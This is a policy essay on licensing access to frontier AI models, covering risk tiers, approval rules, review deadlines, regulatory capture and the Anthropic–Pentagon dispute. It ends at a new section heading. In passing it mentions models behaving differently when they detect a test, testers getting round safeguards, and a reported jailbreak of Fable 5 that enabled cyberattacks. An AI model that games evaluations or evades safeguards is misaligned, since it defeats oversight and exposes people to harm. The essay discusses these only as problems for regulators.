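Tests have other problems that more attempts would not solve. The institute's simulated network had no defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a well-run company. Other tests may understate a model's ability, because users later find better prompts and tools than the testers had. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Biological tests are harder still. No responsible tester would let a model guide someone through making a real weapon, so testers have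 to use written questions and harmless substitutes, then judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

A sensible regulator would therefore treat a test result as the least a model can do, and choose the stricter tier when the plausible range of the model's abilities crosses a boundary between tiers. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a scoring system with a similar margin. Each AI system would receive separate scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of audit. It would have to reach the minimum on every score, so a good score for control could not make up for a bad one for risk. In safety-critical uses, even the low end of each score's margin of error would have to reach the minimum.

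A separate minimum for each criterion is worth keeping. The scores are less convincing, because there is no agreed way to rate a model's alignment out of 100, and a precise number could hide a rough guess. Saparning's paper proposes the system but reports no trial of it. A regulator would do better to publish the tier, the tests used to assign it as far as secrecy allows, and how confident the testers were.

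### Who has to prove what

Approval regulation, as Mark and Scher call it, requires a company to demonstrate that its product is safe before marketing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way. It reviews full reports of clinical studies and weighs benefit against risk, but does not test drugs itself, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. An AI regulator should put the same burden on the developer, who has the model and the money to test it. But it should also run some tests of its own so that it does not repeat the developer's mistakes.

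No developer can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, so the law has to ask for something a developer can show. For the hospitals' model, the regulator would consider four things:

- **Capability:** how much more a novice, or an expert, can do with the model than without it
- **Safeguards:** how much time and skill independent testers needed to get round them
- **Security of the weights:** whether a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could steal them
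- **What is already available:** whether users can get much the same help from a public model

The availability of public models with the same capabilities can justify leniency, but only after testing. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and a regulator could have checked that claim by running the models side by side.

The regulator could approve the model, refuse it, or approve it on conditions. In this case it would probably require the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service, verify users' identities, keep logs, and report any theft or serious misuse within a day. Permission for one form of access should not imply permission for another, so a developer that wanted to publish the model's weights should have to apply again. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate approvals to build a reactor and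 to operate it, as Mark and Scher note.

Once the regulator has granted permission, the burden should shift to the regulator to justify withdrawing that permission, because the developer and its customers now rely on the model. American law may require some version of this, because the Constitution guarantees fair procedure when the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. They also expect courts to examine limits on release as possible restrictions on speech, and think an approval system with proper procedural safeguards would probably survive that review.

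### Legislature or experts?

Testers can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority on how much harm the public should accept or whether a hospital's safety matters more than a bank's. Elected legislators should settle those questions because voters can remove them over their answers.

Existing laws and bills mostly don't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act defines the size of a catastrophe in numbers, but requires only that the risk of one be "foreseeable and material", which an official could read as one chance in ten or one in a million. A more useful statute would limit the total chance per year of such a catastrophe from all the access the regulator approves. Experts would then choose the tests, estimate the risks and decide which combinations of models and users fit under the limit.

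Legislators may be reluctant to vote for a number that seems to imply that some deaths are acceptable. But a vague standard also allows some deaths, and it lets officials decide how many without telling anyone. The regulator could propose a figure and publish its reasoning, and the legislature could adopt the figure by an ordinary vote and revisit it every few years.

A legislature could also make a few individual decisions itself. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress vote on particular government uses of AI, after negotiating over safeguards, permitted purposes and authorised users. That process would be far too slow for a hospital, but it might suit a rare, irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights of a middle-tier model.

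### The hospitals apply

The hospital group now asks to use the model. Under the Select Agent Program, an applicant in its position would go through these steps:

1. The organisation names a "Responsible Official", who has authority to act for it and must be physically present at the site.
2. It applies for a certificate that covers one location, particular agents and specific activities. It needs approval before it changes any of them.
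3. Each person who will handle the material sends the FBI a form and two fingerprint cards for a security check. The health or agriculture authorities then decide.
4. Approvals last three years at most. If a person's access ends early, the Responsible Official must report that immediately, with the reasons.

eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* separates two kinds of refusal. Officials must refuse people in certain categories set by statute, such as those with serious criminal convictions. They may refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, or when refusal is necessary to protect public health and safety. Anyone they refuse can appeal. An AI law could copy this division, which makes clear cases quick and forces officials to explain the others.

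The programme denied access to 18 people in 2024. This low number is hard to interpret because people who expect to fail may never apply. Background checks are also better at catching people with a record than trusted insiders who misuse their access. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. A regulator therefore has to limit what approved users can do as well as choose them carefully.

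The programme's grounds for refusal do not cover whether the research is worth doing. An AI regulator may have to consider this as well, because it may not be able to give access to every trustworthy applicant.

| Criterion | What the hospitals should show | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A list of the systems they will test | Plans to test systems they do not own |
| Identity | Named users and a responsible official | Unnamed contractors or hidden owners |
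| Security | Separate accounts, full logs, trained staff | A past break-in they have not fixed |
| Public benefit | Many patients depend on the systems, and staff can repair the flaws | Nobody available to make repairs |
| Fair distribution | They have no similar protection now | Another approved user already covers the same systems |

The regulator could easily overlook whether an applicant can repair the flaws it finds. If a hospital finds 500 flaws in its systems and can fix only ten, it has created a list of 490 ways to attack it.

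A security firm that tests other people's systems would also need written consent from each client. It might have more staff with access than a single hospital and so present more risk. But one firm could serve a hundred small hospitals that could never qualify on their own.

### A rule for one applicant

Let *B* be the benefit if the hospitals use the model properly for a year, *H* the harm if someone misuses their access, and *p* the probability of misuse. The expected benefit is (1 − *p*)*B* and the expected harm is *pH*. Access is worth granting if the first is larger, which means

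*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

Suppose proper use would prevent $10 million of damage and misuse would cause $10 billion. The regulator should then approve the hospitals' access only if it thinks the chance of misuse is below 10 million ÷ 10.01 billion, or about 0.1%.

Conditions on use can change the decision far more than closer study of the applicant. If the developer monitors the hospitals' accounts and can stop an attack early, misuse might cause $100 million of damage instead of $10 billion. The highest acceptable probability of misuse then rises to 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%, and an applicant that was too risky becomes easy to approve. This is a strong argument for hosted access with close monitoring, and against giving any user a copy of the weights.

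*B* and *H* should count only what access to this model adds. If attackers can already do $9 billion of the damage with a public model, *H* falls to $1 billion and the limit rises to about 1%. But a public model that helps attackers probably helps defenders as well. If it already provides 90% of the benefit, *B* falls to $1 million and the limit returns to about 0.1%. A developer that subtracts the harm a rival's model already makes possible must also subtract the benefit that model already provides.

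Because the rule measures benefit in money, it favours applicants with more money to protect. A bank that could prevent $100 million of damage would face a limit of about 1%, while a rural clinic that could prevent $1 million would face one of about 0.01%. The calculation largely leaves out patients who might die if the clinic's systems fail, unless someone puts a value on their lives. Legislators should correct this bias, and could do so by setting that value or by reserving some places for essential services.

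### Two hundred applicants

A regulator that applied this rule to each applicant separately could still approve too many. Suppose it admits 200 users, each with an independent 0.05% chance per year of leaking access to an attacker. Every one of them is comfortably under the 0.1% limit. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 9.5% per year.

Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

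Together, the 200 approvals bring roughly $2 billion of expected benefit a year against $1 billion of expected harm, so on average they are still worthwhile. But averages may be the wrong guide when the harm is a single disaster. A public that accepts a one-in-2,000 chance of losing $10 billion might well refuse a chance of nearly one in ten. The benefits also overlap more as the list grows, because the 200th user will find many of the same flaws as the first 199.

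This is why the legislature's limit should apply to the total risk. If the limit were 1% per year, the regulator could admit only 20 of these users, or all 200 if better security cut each user's risk to a tenth.

| Approved users | Chance of a leak each year, at 0.05% per user | At 0.005% per user |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 4.9% |

The regulator would have to ration this total, because each approval would use up some of it. An applicant with weak security would leave room for fewer others, so the regulator would have a fair reason to insist on improvements.

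The calculation assumes that users fail independently. If all 200 log in through the same identity service, one flaw in it could expose them all at once, and better security at any single hospital would not help. The regulator should look for such shared weaknesses across applications, because reviewing each application alone would not reveal them.

It also could not confirm a figure as low as 0.05% from experience. With 200 users, it would need about 30 years without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher. In 2024, the Select Agent Program, which has many more people, recorded no thefts. Of the nine losses reported to it, eight turned out to be record-keeping errors, and the material was recovered in the ninth. None of the 273 reported releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory.

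That is a good record, but it depends on people noticing what goes wrong. A Defense Department laboratory mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years before anyone discovered it, according to a government audit quoted in Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017). A regulator should therefore assume that its estimate of *p* is too low, and test that estimate by staging attempts to steal or misuse access.

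### How long should a review take?

The hospitals and the developer both need an answer soon. The voluntary US review and the bills in Congress give officials between 21 and 45 days with a model. Fixed deadlines are the obvious way to guarantee speed, but research on medicines suggests they may have drawbacks.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing money for staff. The deadline was six months for important new treatments and 12 months, later ten, for the rest. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the change, approvals clustered just before the deadlines. For drugs with a six-month limit, the approval rate was about eight times higher in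 the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is probably imprecise. They suspect that the rush cut short the final discussions, in which officials settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

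The finding is in dispute. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported errors in the data and missing explanatory factors. When they corrected for these, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The original result could also be explained by difficult drugs taking longer to review and causing more problems later, whether or not there is a deadline.

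Other evidence makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Those drugs had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Public holidays have no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to assess, so haste seems a plausible cause. Overall, the evidence supports caution about rigid deadlines, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

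Deadlines also brought benefits. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites a report that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees also paid for extra staff, so the deadlines were not the only cause. An AI regulator with no time limit could block a model by never deciding.

Congress has options between these extremes. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which is about writing regulations, describes a range from nonbinding time frames to hard deadlines with penalties. An AI regulator could have 30 days to decide on a model, with one 30-day extension if it publishes its reasons. Its budget should not depend on meeting the target, because that dependence made late decisions so costly for the FDA.

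In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a Cato Institute brief on their paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies that would also suit AI: spreading approvals more evenly over time, and reviewing some approvals from busy periods again before they become final. Since there are about five frontier laboratories, a regulator could schedule their reviews at different times. It could also make any approval granted in the last days of a review provisional and re-examine it a month later. Provisional approval works for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, but not for published weights.

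Applications from users involve narrower questions and should take less time to decide. The Select Agent rules give officials 14 days to decide whether an experimental medical product qualifies for an exemption. A hospital that wants to test only its own systems could reasonably expect a decision within a week, and a security firm with foreign clients might wait a month.

### Monitoring and emergencies

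Supervision would follow approval. The Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for each registered organisation, and each Responsible Official must also arrange a yearly inspection. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. This pace is too slow for AI, where misuse can do damage within hours. The developer would have to continuously monitor for signs of misuse and suspend suspicious accounts itself, while the regulator checked that monitoring and sampled the logs.

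The regulator should inspect most closely where the risk is greatest. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Select Agent Program had not formally assessed which activities were the most dangerous. It also found that the programme was not fully independent, because the two agencies that ran it had their own laboratories that it supervised. By 2020 officials were scheduling inspections by risk, scoring each laboratory on what it held and how well it had followed the rules. Each agency now leads the inspections of the other's laboratories. An AI regulator could use similar scores, and it should apply the same checks to government users of a model as to hospitals.

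If an attacker steals a hospital employee's login, the regulator needs to act before it has all the facts. Under the Select Agent rules, a laboratory that loses its certificate must immediately stop work, secure the material and follow instructions on what to do with it. The revocation stays in force during an appeal. A similar power over AI should begin with the narrowest order that would work. The regulator could suspend one account first, then one organisation or one function of the model, and only then the model itself. Without these intermediate steps, an order can cut off every user, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did.

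An emergency order should state the danger in writing, last days rather than months, and expire unless the regulator renews it on new evidence. The standard of proof can then rise with the length of the order. A credible report might justify a three-day suspension, while a permanent ban should require a full hearing.

An emergency can also justify granting access. The health authorities may exempt a laboratory from the Select Agent rules for 30 days, renewable once, if its help is needed in a public health emergency. If criminals were attacking the hospitals' systems, the group could not wait a week for an ordinary decision. The regulator could give the group's security staff access the same day, with the developer watching every session. That access would lapse unless the hospitals completed a normal application.

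### Renewal

Certificates under the Select Agent Program last three years, which would be too long for AI. It would be better for the regulator to renew a user's permission every year, and to review a model's whenever the developer changed the model substantially or new tests showed that it could do more than the regulator had thought. At renewal, the hospitals would report what they had found and repaired. If they had hardly used the model, their place could go to someone else.

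The regulator should also remove some models from the restricted tier. In January 2025 the CDC removed three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, from the select agent list. All three were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC in 2024, so the change relieved many laboratories of a burden. Restrictions on AI models become outdated much faster than restrictions on germs, because AI capabilities soon become common. A regulator that never relaxed its controls would soon spend most of its time on models no more capable than those anyone could download.

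Lists can also leave out dangerous things. The Select Agent Program covers only certain agents and toxins. Beyond it, no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. A dangerous organism that isn't listed can therefore escape the program's controls. An AI regulator would have less of this problem if it defined its tiers by what models can do instead of naming particular models. It could still miss an ability that nobody had thought to test for, so the hospitals' staff and the developer's engineers should have a direct way to report anything the tests missed.

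## What would keep it from serving the industry or the government of the day?

Good criteria won't help the hospitals if the people applying them want a particular result. An AI company would gain from a regulator that was lenient with its models and strict with its rivals'. A president could use the same regulator to reward supporters and punish critics. Some of the usual safeguards against one danger make the other worse.

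### How companies win over a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. Each company has much more at stake than any one member of the public. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to five AI developers and costs 300 million people the same amount in total. Each developer gains $200 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each person loses about $3 and has little reason even to learn that the rule exists.

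Stigler thought one of the most valuable things an industry could get from the state was the power to keep out competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since 1938. A strict regulator may therefore still be captured by the industry if its strictness mainly hurts newcomers.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people are too quick to conclude that an industry has captured its regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask for evidence that the regulator's decisions repeatedly favour the industry over the public interest, and that the industry worked to bring this about. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. An access regulator that was slightly too lenient with the big laboratories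 might therefore still be worth having.

Companies often use money to influence a regulator indirectly, by funding the politicians who control the agency. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the AI industry. A developer has a less visible influence if only it has run the important tests, because the regulator's staff then have to reason from what the developer chose to measure. An official who hopes to join a company also has a reason not to annoy it.

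Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook without wanting anything from it. James Kwak called this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He thought it most likely when officials see themselves as belonging to the same group as the people they regulate, look up to them, or know them socially. These conditions could easily arise in AI, where public testers and company researchers often trained together and still meet at the same conferences. A regulator that hired mainly from AI safety groups could have the opposite bias and overestimate the danger of each new model.

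### When access becomes a reward or a punishment

The Cato Institute worries more about the government. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argued that any body with the power to clear models for release would probably punish "politically disfavored companies". Londoño thinks the risk is particularly high for AI because people use it to express themselves. But Londoño considers the informal arrangements of 2026 worse than a formal licensing system, which would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals. An administration that wants to retaliate now needs only a legal tool, such as export controls. In October, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) added that limits on the government were as urgent as limits on the companies.

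Londoño also claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, and cites the suspension of Fable 5. That example doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic said the government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards. If so, the episode suggests that cooperating does little to protect companies, which is arguably worse.

An elected government is entitled to change policy, so political influence on a regulator is not always misuse. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that US officials tightened the rules for designating risky financial firms in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026. A new government could also raise or lower the threshold for restricted models. It would misuse its power if it treated companies with similar models differently for reasons unrelated to the danger those models pose.

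### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon are on record because Anthropic sued. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

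On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

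Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon's written justification, a four-page memorandum, was dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

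Two federal courts have reached different results on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and gone beyond the statute it relied on. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

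The difference lies partly in the statutes. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Washington court read a broader 2018 law to cover anyone who might, for any motive, manipulate a product so that it stopped working as required. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

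Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

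The ultimatum, the public attacks and the order of events are established, but the courts have not settled whether every measure was lawful. Neither ruling decided why the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that joined the Cato Institute in a brief supporting Anthropic.

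The strongest warning for an access regulator is how quickly other agencies followed Trump's lead. The day after his post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The SEC told staff to remove Claude from its website. These decisions concerned office software, and Judge Lin found that the SEC had not taken final action. But Congress designed both commissions to be independent, and they acted before the Supreme Court ruled in June that presidents could dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

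A developer with large federal contracts might also accept an unfair decision about its model for fear of losing those contracts. Constitutional law offers some protection, but scholars disagree about how much it should. Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an article by Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham, that argues against constitutional rights for AI companies in government contracts. A statute could forbid officials to consider a company's contracts or political statements when they decide on access, and let the company sue if they did.

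### Does independence on paper work in practice?

Political scientists have tried to measure how much legal protection matters. Fabrizio Gilardi scored European regulators between 0 and 1 on their formal independence. The scores reflect only what the statutes say about features such as the terms of the regulators' heads, the source of their budgets and whether anyone can overturn their decisions.

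Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop measured agencies' independence in practice by the turnover among their heads, since a head who leaves early may have fallen out with the government. They found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure. The measure is imperfect because a head who does whatever ministers want may also serve a full term.

Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared a small group of European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The age of the agency, the number of political actors who could block a change in the law, and membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. A new American regulator would have no long record, but it could build close ties with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff would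 notice an odd decision about a model they had also tested.

Governments can also respond to an agency's independence by appointing their allies to run it. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 Western European countries in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016). The more independent an agency was in law, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. Politicians seem to choose appointees more carefully when they can't give them orders later.

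Independence still appears to be worth having. In a 2018 study of competition authorities, Koop and Hanretty found that formally independent ones made better decisions. Formal accountability to politicians had no systematic effect on the quality of decisions, which suggests that answering to parliament need not make a regulator worse at its job. Together, these studies support strong legal protection, provided that someone also checks how the regulator behaves. An audit office could regularly compare the regulator's decisions on similar models from different companies to look for favouritism.

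### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The arrangement gave the FAA expertise it could not have hired, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate more.

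Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The company made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that several Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with a potentially catastrophic result, but had not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

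In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act for the agency, and to give them FAA advisers. It also prohibited managers from interfering with their work and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA continued to delegate work to these employees. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still affect their pay.

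An AI regulator will face the same temptation to rely on developers' own testers. It could use their results for routine checks but should test any new or unusually dangerous capability itself. It should also review a model again after any change that makes it more capable, as should have happened when Boeing changed its software.

### Credit ratings before 2008

From 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from approved private agencies. Other regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, which gave the agencies an official role with little supervision. In the early 1970s the agencies had also begun to charge the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who bought them.

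The change in who pays for bond ratings gives unusually clear evidence about who should pay an evaluator, because Moody's began charging issuers before Standard & Poor's did. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during that period. Once Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

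Before the financial crisis, issuers could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency offered the best rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, created an SEC office to examine the agencies every year, and required the agencies to review the recent work of analysts who left to join a company they had rated. Congress also asked the SEC to consider having a board assign agencies to issuers, but the SEC never adopted such a system, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

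Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, but an AI regulator could adopt all of them.

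### A lay majority for fertility clinics

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos. Parliament set some limits itself, such as a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and left individual decisions to the Authority. Nobody who has ever been a doctor or worked with embryos can be its chair or deputy chair. At least a third of the other members, but fewer than half, must come from medicine, embryology or the funding of embryo research. On a board of 14, that means four or five people, a smaller share than the ten of 22 seats that FINRA gives its industry.

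The lay majority did not prevent poor supervision. In 2002 it emerged that a woman treated at a clinic in Leeds had given birth to twins after the clinic used the wrong man's sperm. An independent inquiry criticised the Authority's inspections as well as the clinic. The Authority now requires a second person to witness each step at which staff could confuse samples. Lay members can ask hard questions, but they depend on inspectors to know what is happening in a laboratory.

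It also did not protect the Authority from politicians. In 2010 the government announced plans to abolish the Authority and give its work to other regulators, but it dropped the plans in 2013 after a public consultation. Ministers also appoint the lay members. For AI, a limit on industry seats would reduce the companies' influence, but it could increase the government's if government officials chose all the other members.

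### Which safeguards would help?

The main proposals for AI would probably affect the two dangers as follows.

| Safeguard | Influence of companies | Influence of government |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money for standards | Lower | Higher if legislators renew it every year |
| Company money tied to guaranteed access | Lower | Higher if security agencies can use that access |
| Limits on moving to and from companies | Lower | Higher if staff have nowhere else to go |
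| Several evaluators | Lower if companies cannot choose among them | Lower if officials cannot choose among their results |
| Published record of contacts | Lower | Lower |

Nguyen and colleagues want companies to fund shared testing equipment but not standards, and suggest channelling the money through a body like MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks for the industry. Shared equipment would make different evaluators' results comparable. It would also give the companies some influence over what testers can measure, so the people who write the standards should be free to use other tools.

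Congress, the obvious source of outside money, could punish an unwelcome standard by cutting the body's next budget if it funded the body annually. A one-time endowment from Congress would be safer. If writing standards cost $20 million a year and the body spent 4% of its fund annually, the endowment would need to be $500 million. That money would be hard for Congress to take back, but Congress would also find it harder to correct a body that had gone wrong, so it should keep the power to change the body's legal duties.

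**Access.** An evaluator with a secure budget is still weak if the company decides how much to show. Mehta offers a way to express this:

credited testing hours = hours worked × independence of the tester × level of access.

Each of the last two factors has a maximum of 1. Mehta suggests 1.0 for access to a model's weights and internal workings and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions, but describes these figures as placeholders. On this scale, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count as 1,000 with full access but only 200 through the public interface. A company could therefore reduce the credited testing by four-fifths by restricting the evaluator's access, without cutting its budget.

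This is the case for tying a company's funding to access, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. But security agencies could use the evaluator to gain access to models they want for their own operations, so an agreement should allow access only for testing. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

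Research on officials who move to industry is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 SEC lawyers, found that those hoping to move to private practice were mostly tougher in court, apparently because winning demonstrated their skill. The danger seems greatest when officials judge a company they hope to join.

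A narrow rule would therefore do more good than a ban on working in AI. Testers should have to report any job talks with a developer and stop working on its cases at once. If they join the developer, a colleague should re-examine their last year of work on its models. The regulator could also pay testers to wait a year before joining a company they had judged. If it had 100 testers on $250,000 each and 15 left this way every year, that would add $3.75 million, or 15%, to the payroll.

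Stricter limits could make staff more dependent on the government, because engineers who can quickly find another job are freer to resist a minister. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to serve. That would help most if universities, foreign institutes and non-profit evaluators also hired these people, so that they could leave the government without joining a developer. Engineers on loan from companies could build shared equipment but should not judge models.

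**Several evaluators.** Leicht's *Locked Down* argues for dividing power over AI security between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. An administration that wanted a false finding would have to persuade several organisations. But if developers choose their evaluators, they can shop for a lenient one, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. The regulator should assign evaluators at random from a qualified pool and pay them from a common fund.

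If three evaluators disagree about a model, a minister may cite only the result that supports a decision already made. The regulator should send all three results to its whole board and to the developer, and at least publish that the evaluators disagreed. The risk of espionage is also a reason to limit full access to two or three evaluators.

The public learned of private contacts in 2026, such as Lutnick's conversation with Sam Altman about GPT-5.6, only from the press. A law could require the regulator to publish any contact about a pending decision, including who was involved and what they asked for. The Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it on many pending matters to file a summary, normally within two business days. For AI, the duty would have to cover the White House, cabinet members and legislators as well as companies, because a president can have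 more influence on a decision than a lobbyist.

A register of contacts would not reveal conversations that both sides hid, or an outlook they shared without discussing it. It could also deter people from reporting accidents. The law should therefore protect the identity of employees who report a danger in confidence, while still requiring a record that a report was received. Deliberately hiding a contact should be an offence, and a company or applicant that lost a case should be able to have it reopened if a hidden contact is discovered.

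## How could the public check decisions that rest on secret evidence?

A register of contacts would show who had spoken to the regulator, but not whether the evidence supported its decision. That evidence is often hard to publish. If the regulator restricts a model because a tester has found a way round its safeguards, a full statement of reasons would reveal the method to attackers before the developer could fix the problem. But if it gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it was responding to a real danger or doing a favour for one of the developer's rivals.

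The public could not check the reasons for the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce normally keeps such letters private, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained, and it published neither the order nor the reasons for it. Two days after the order, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the security concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic said the flaws were minor. Even after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, readers could not judge between the two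 accounts.

### Three versions of the same reasons

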